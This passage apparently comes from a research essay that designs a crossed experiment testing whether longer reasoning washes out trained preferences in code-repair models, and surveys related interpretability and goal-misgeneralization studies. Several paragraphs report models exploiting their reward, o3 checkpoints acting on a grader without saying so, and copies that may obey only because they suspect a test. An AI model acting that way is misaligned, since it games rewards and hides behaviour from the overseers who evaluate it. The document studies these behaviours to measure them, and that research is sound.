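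An experiment on objectives should therefore cut the text off before it states a choice, then have the second model continue it. The second model's own tendencies will also affect the result. On general-knowledge questions, Cheng and colleagues found that 64% of first correct answers came before the text revealed the answer, even when the model had to answer immediately, probably because the model could often answer correctly without the text.

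A transfer may also fail only because the reader is too weak to follow good reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes models that gave a wrong answer even though the text they received had already stated the right one.

*Thought Branches* (2025) offers a way to find where an influence enters the reasoning. The experimenters took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint about the answer, but that never mentioned the hint. They placed its opening sentences under the same question without the hint, sampled 100 answers, and repeated this with longer openings. Experimenters could use the same procedure to trace the influence of a training reward by giving the opening sentences to a differently trained copy of the model instead of removing a hint from the prompt.

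### Changing a model's internal activity

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about what goals do inside a model. The researchers gave a 32-billion-weight coding model requests that each listed two to four small tasks, and studied its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier text. The combined output of 122 heads indicated which task the model would do next, several tokens before it began.

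Sen Sharma and colleagues then replaced what a wider set of 250 heads read from the request with the internal record of a different request. The model carried out the other request's next task about 94% of the time, even when the two programs were in different languages. They conclude that the model repeatedly looks up the goal in the prompt, compares it with the work already done, and does what remains, rather than forming a goal once and carrying it forward.

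This result supports the view that the prompt supplies the goal, because the prompt directed the work throughout. But no trained preference opposed the requests. The missing experiment is to swap the request in the same way in two copies of the model trained on opposite rewards, and check whether the new request redirects both equally well.

Such methods often fail, and a failure proves little. Dalton could read from a model's internal activity whether a column in an addition problem had a carry, but couldn't reliably change the carry. One method never produced the expected answer in 64 pairs of problems, and another produced it in 1.6% of cases at one checkpoint and 12.5% at another. The model may store the carry in several places, or Dalton may have made changes in the wrong places.

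Random controls matter too. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), pushing a model's activity in a direction linked to a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, and so did a random push of the same size. Sen Sharma and colleagues' comparison is more convincing. When they transplanted information about which tasks were already done, the model chose the predicted next task about 57% of the time, against 3% with random heads. The nearest equivalent for a trained objective is the suppression of Claude Fable 5's representation of a grader, which Højmark and colleagues describe.

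### A crossed experiment

To show whether longer reasoning weakens the influence of training, which none of these designs does alone, an experimenter has to vary the training reward, the prompt goal and the reasoning budget together.

The experiment would train ten copies of one capable model to repair programs. All ten would receive a reward only if the repair passes thorough tests. Five copies would receive extra reward for a faster program, and the other five for a smaller change to the code. The training prompts would ask only for a repair, so neither extra reward would teach a copy to disobey an instruction.

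At test time, each copy gets 200 new tasks in which the fastest correct repair differs from the smallest one. The prompt sets one or the other as the goal, and the copy may use up to 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. With ten attempts per task in each condition, there are 160,000 attempts across 16 cells (two rewards, two prompt goals and four token budgets).

In half of the conditions, the prompt asks for what training rewarded, and in the other half it asks for the opposite. The main measure is how often the copies follow the trained target when the prompt asks for the opposite. Both rewards and both prompts are necessary because the original model may already favour one target, such as small changes. That preference would raise the figure for copies trained on small changes and lower it for copies trained on speed, so averaging the two figures largely removes its effect.

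The table gives hypothetical results for four possible outcomes. "Disagreement" is the chance that the same copy makes different choices in two attempts at the same task.

| Outcome | Follows trained target, 1,000 tokens | Follows trained target, 64,000 tokens | Disagreement, 1,000 tokens | Disagreement, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing out | 40% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Persistence | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
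| Amplification | 40% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| No stable target | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

*Hypothetical figures, for cells in which the prompt goal opposes the training reward.*

A fall from 40% to 3% would support the view that good reasoning makes imprecise training unimportant. The cells where prompt and reward agree provide a check. Suppose the prompt asks for the fastest program. With 1,000 tokens, copies trained on speed might choose it 90% of the time, and copies trained on small changes 60% of the time. If both groups choose it 97% of the time with 64,000 tokens, the difference in training no longer affects the choice.

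A steady 40% would mean that reasoning leaves the trained preference as strong as before. A rise to 80% would mean that reasoning strengthens it, for example by finding arguments for the repair the copy already favours. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) gives tentative evidence of such strengthening. In models that had partly learned a tendency to exploit their reward, longer reasoning accompanied more of the internal activity linked to exploitation. This is only a correlation, and it faded in models that had learned the tendency thoroughly.

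The experimenter needs to know how often repeated attempts at the same task disagree, for the same reason that Hägele and colleagues measured variance. Two copies of a model can both follow the trained target 40% of the time overall but differ in consistency. If one copy always follows the target on 40% of the tasks and never on the rest, it will make the same choice in every attempt at a task. If the other has a 40% chance of following the target on every task, two attempts at the same task will disagree 48% of the time.

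A copy can have a target even when its attempts disagree more. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at different lengths. Longer reasoning could make a model's most common answer correct on more problems even as its individual answers became more scattered. The experimenter should also record the most common choice on each task. If that choice stays the same while the attempts scatter, the copy has a target and pursues it unreliably. If it changes from one batch of attempts to the next, there is probably no stable target.

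Repeated training runs matter because even thousands of answers from one trained copy can't show how much results vary between runs. If the share of answers that follow the trained target typically varies by 10 percentage points between runs, the average of five runs is uncertain by about 4.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 40% to 3%, but not a small change. In Yan and Hewitt's coding task, which had three runs per condition, the reasoning stayed detailed in some runs and shrank to a few words in others, even with the same model and reward.

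### Confounds

If a copy recognises the test, its trained objective could appear to wash out when it hasn't. Longer reasoning gives the copy more chances to suspect that someone is checking whether it obeys, and it may then follow the prompt for that reason alone. A choice between speed and small changes should arouse less suspicion than one between honesty and cheating, but the experimenter should still count how often the reasoning mentions a test, though that count will probably be too low. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but wrote about the grader in only 30–32%. Teaching the copies opposite beliefs about what users want, instead of stating a goal in the prompt, would avoid some of this problem but would require training a separate copy for each belief.

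Copies may also misread the prompt. For example, "Make the smallest repair" could mean changing the fewest lines or affecting the fewest features. The experimenter can show each copy two finished repairs, ask which one the request calls for, and exclude the tasks it gets wrong. If researchers check understanding from internal activity instead, it matters when they measure it. Arghal and colleagues found that their maze-playing model's activity held more information about the layout and later moves before the model reasoned, and was more focused on the next move afterwards.

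Differences in ability are harder to remove, because practice in writing fast programs makes a copy better at writing them. The copy may submit a fast program only because it failed to find a smaller repair. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows a useful check on agents that learned to look for cheese in a maze. The agents did well in mazes where the intended goal and the accidental one coincided. In mazes where the goals differed, they scored low on the intended goal and high on the accidental one, so lack of ability doesn't explain their failures.

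The crossed experiment could also include two versions of every task. In one, the copy has to find its own repair, and in the other, it chooses between two correct repairs that the experimenter supplies. If longer reasoning reduces the trained target's share only when the copy finds its own repair, reasoning has overcome training's influence on which plans the copy generates. If the share falls in both versions, reasoning has also changed how the copy ranks plans, which people who stress training consider much less likely.

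A limit of 64,000 tokens has no effect on a copy that stops after 3,000, so the experimenter should record how many tokens each attempt used and whether the copy stopped by itself. The experimenter could also pause each copy at fixed points, ask for its current choice and then let it continue. This would show whether its preference changed or it merely stopped at a different moment. Sorting attempts by their natural length would not replace these pauses, because copies reason longer when they are stuck.

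Finally, results from small models may not hold for the most capable ones. Even the 32-billion-weight model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied did not reliably keep to a sub-goal when they planted obstacles. Training length may also matter. Yan and Hewitt trained their models for 120 to 800 steps, and a preference learned that quickly may be easier to reason away than one from a company's full reinforcement learning. An experimenter could vary model size and training length to see whether either changes the results.

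### Cells that existing studies fill

| Study | Training rewards | Prompt goals | Reasoning budgets | Training runs per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Several | One | No written reasoning | Five |
| Yan and Hewitt | Two per task | One, stated or left out | One | Three |
| Højmark and colleagues, on o3 | One, at four checkpoints | Beliefs varied instead | One | One |
| Arike and colleagues, on trading | Not varied | Two | Not varied systematically | None |
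| Gema and colleagues, on longer reasoning | Not varied | Not set against training | Several | None |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Not varied | Many | Not varied | None |

Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Some compared rewards under one prompt goal, some compared prompt goals in models whose training the researchers didn't control, and some compared budgets without a known conflict between prompt and training. Nobody seems to have tested models trained on opposite rewards with opposite prompt goals at more than one budget. Nor does anyone seem to have exchanged reasoning between such models under a new prompt goal, or altered internal activity in models whose rival trained objectives are known.

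Yan and Hewitt's word-limit task would be an easy place to start, because one set of their models has already learned to keep within a limit and the other to exceed it. An experimenter could ask both sets for short answers and then for long ones, in wording that neither saw in training, and repeat the test at several budgets. The ability check would be simple, since all of these models can write both short and long answers.
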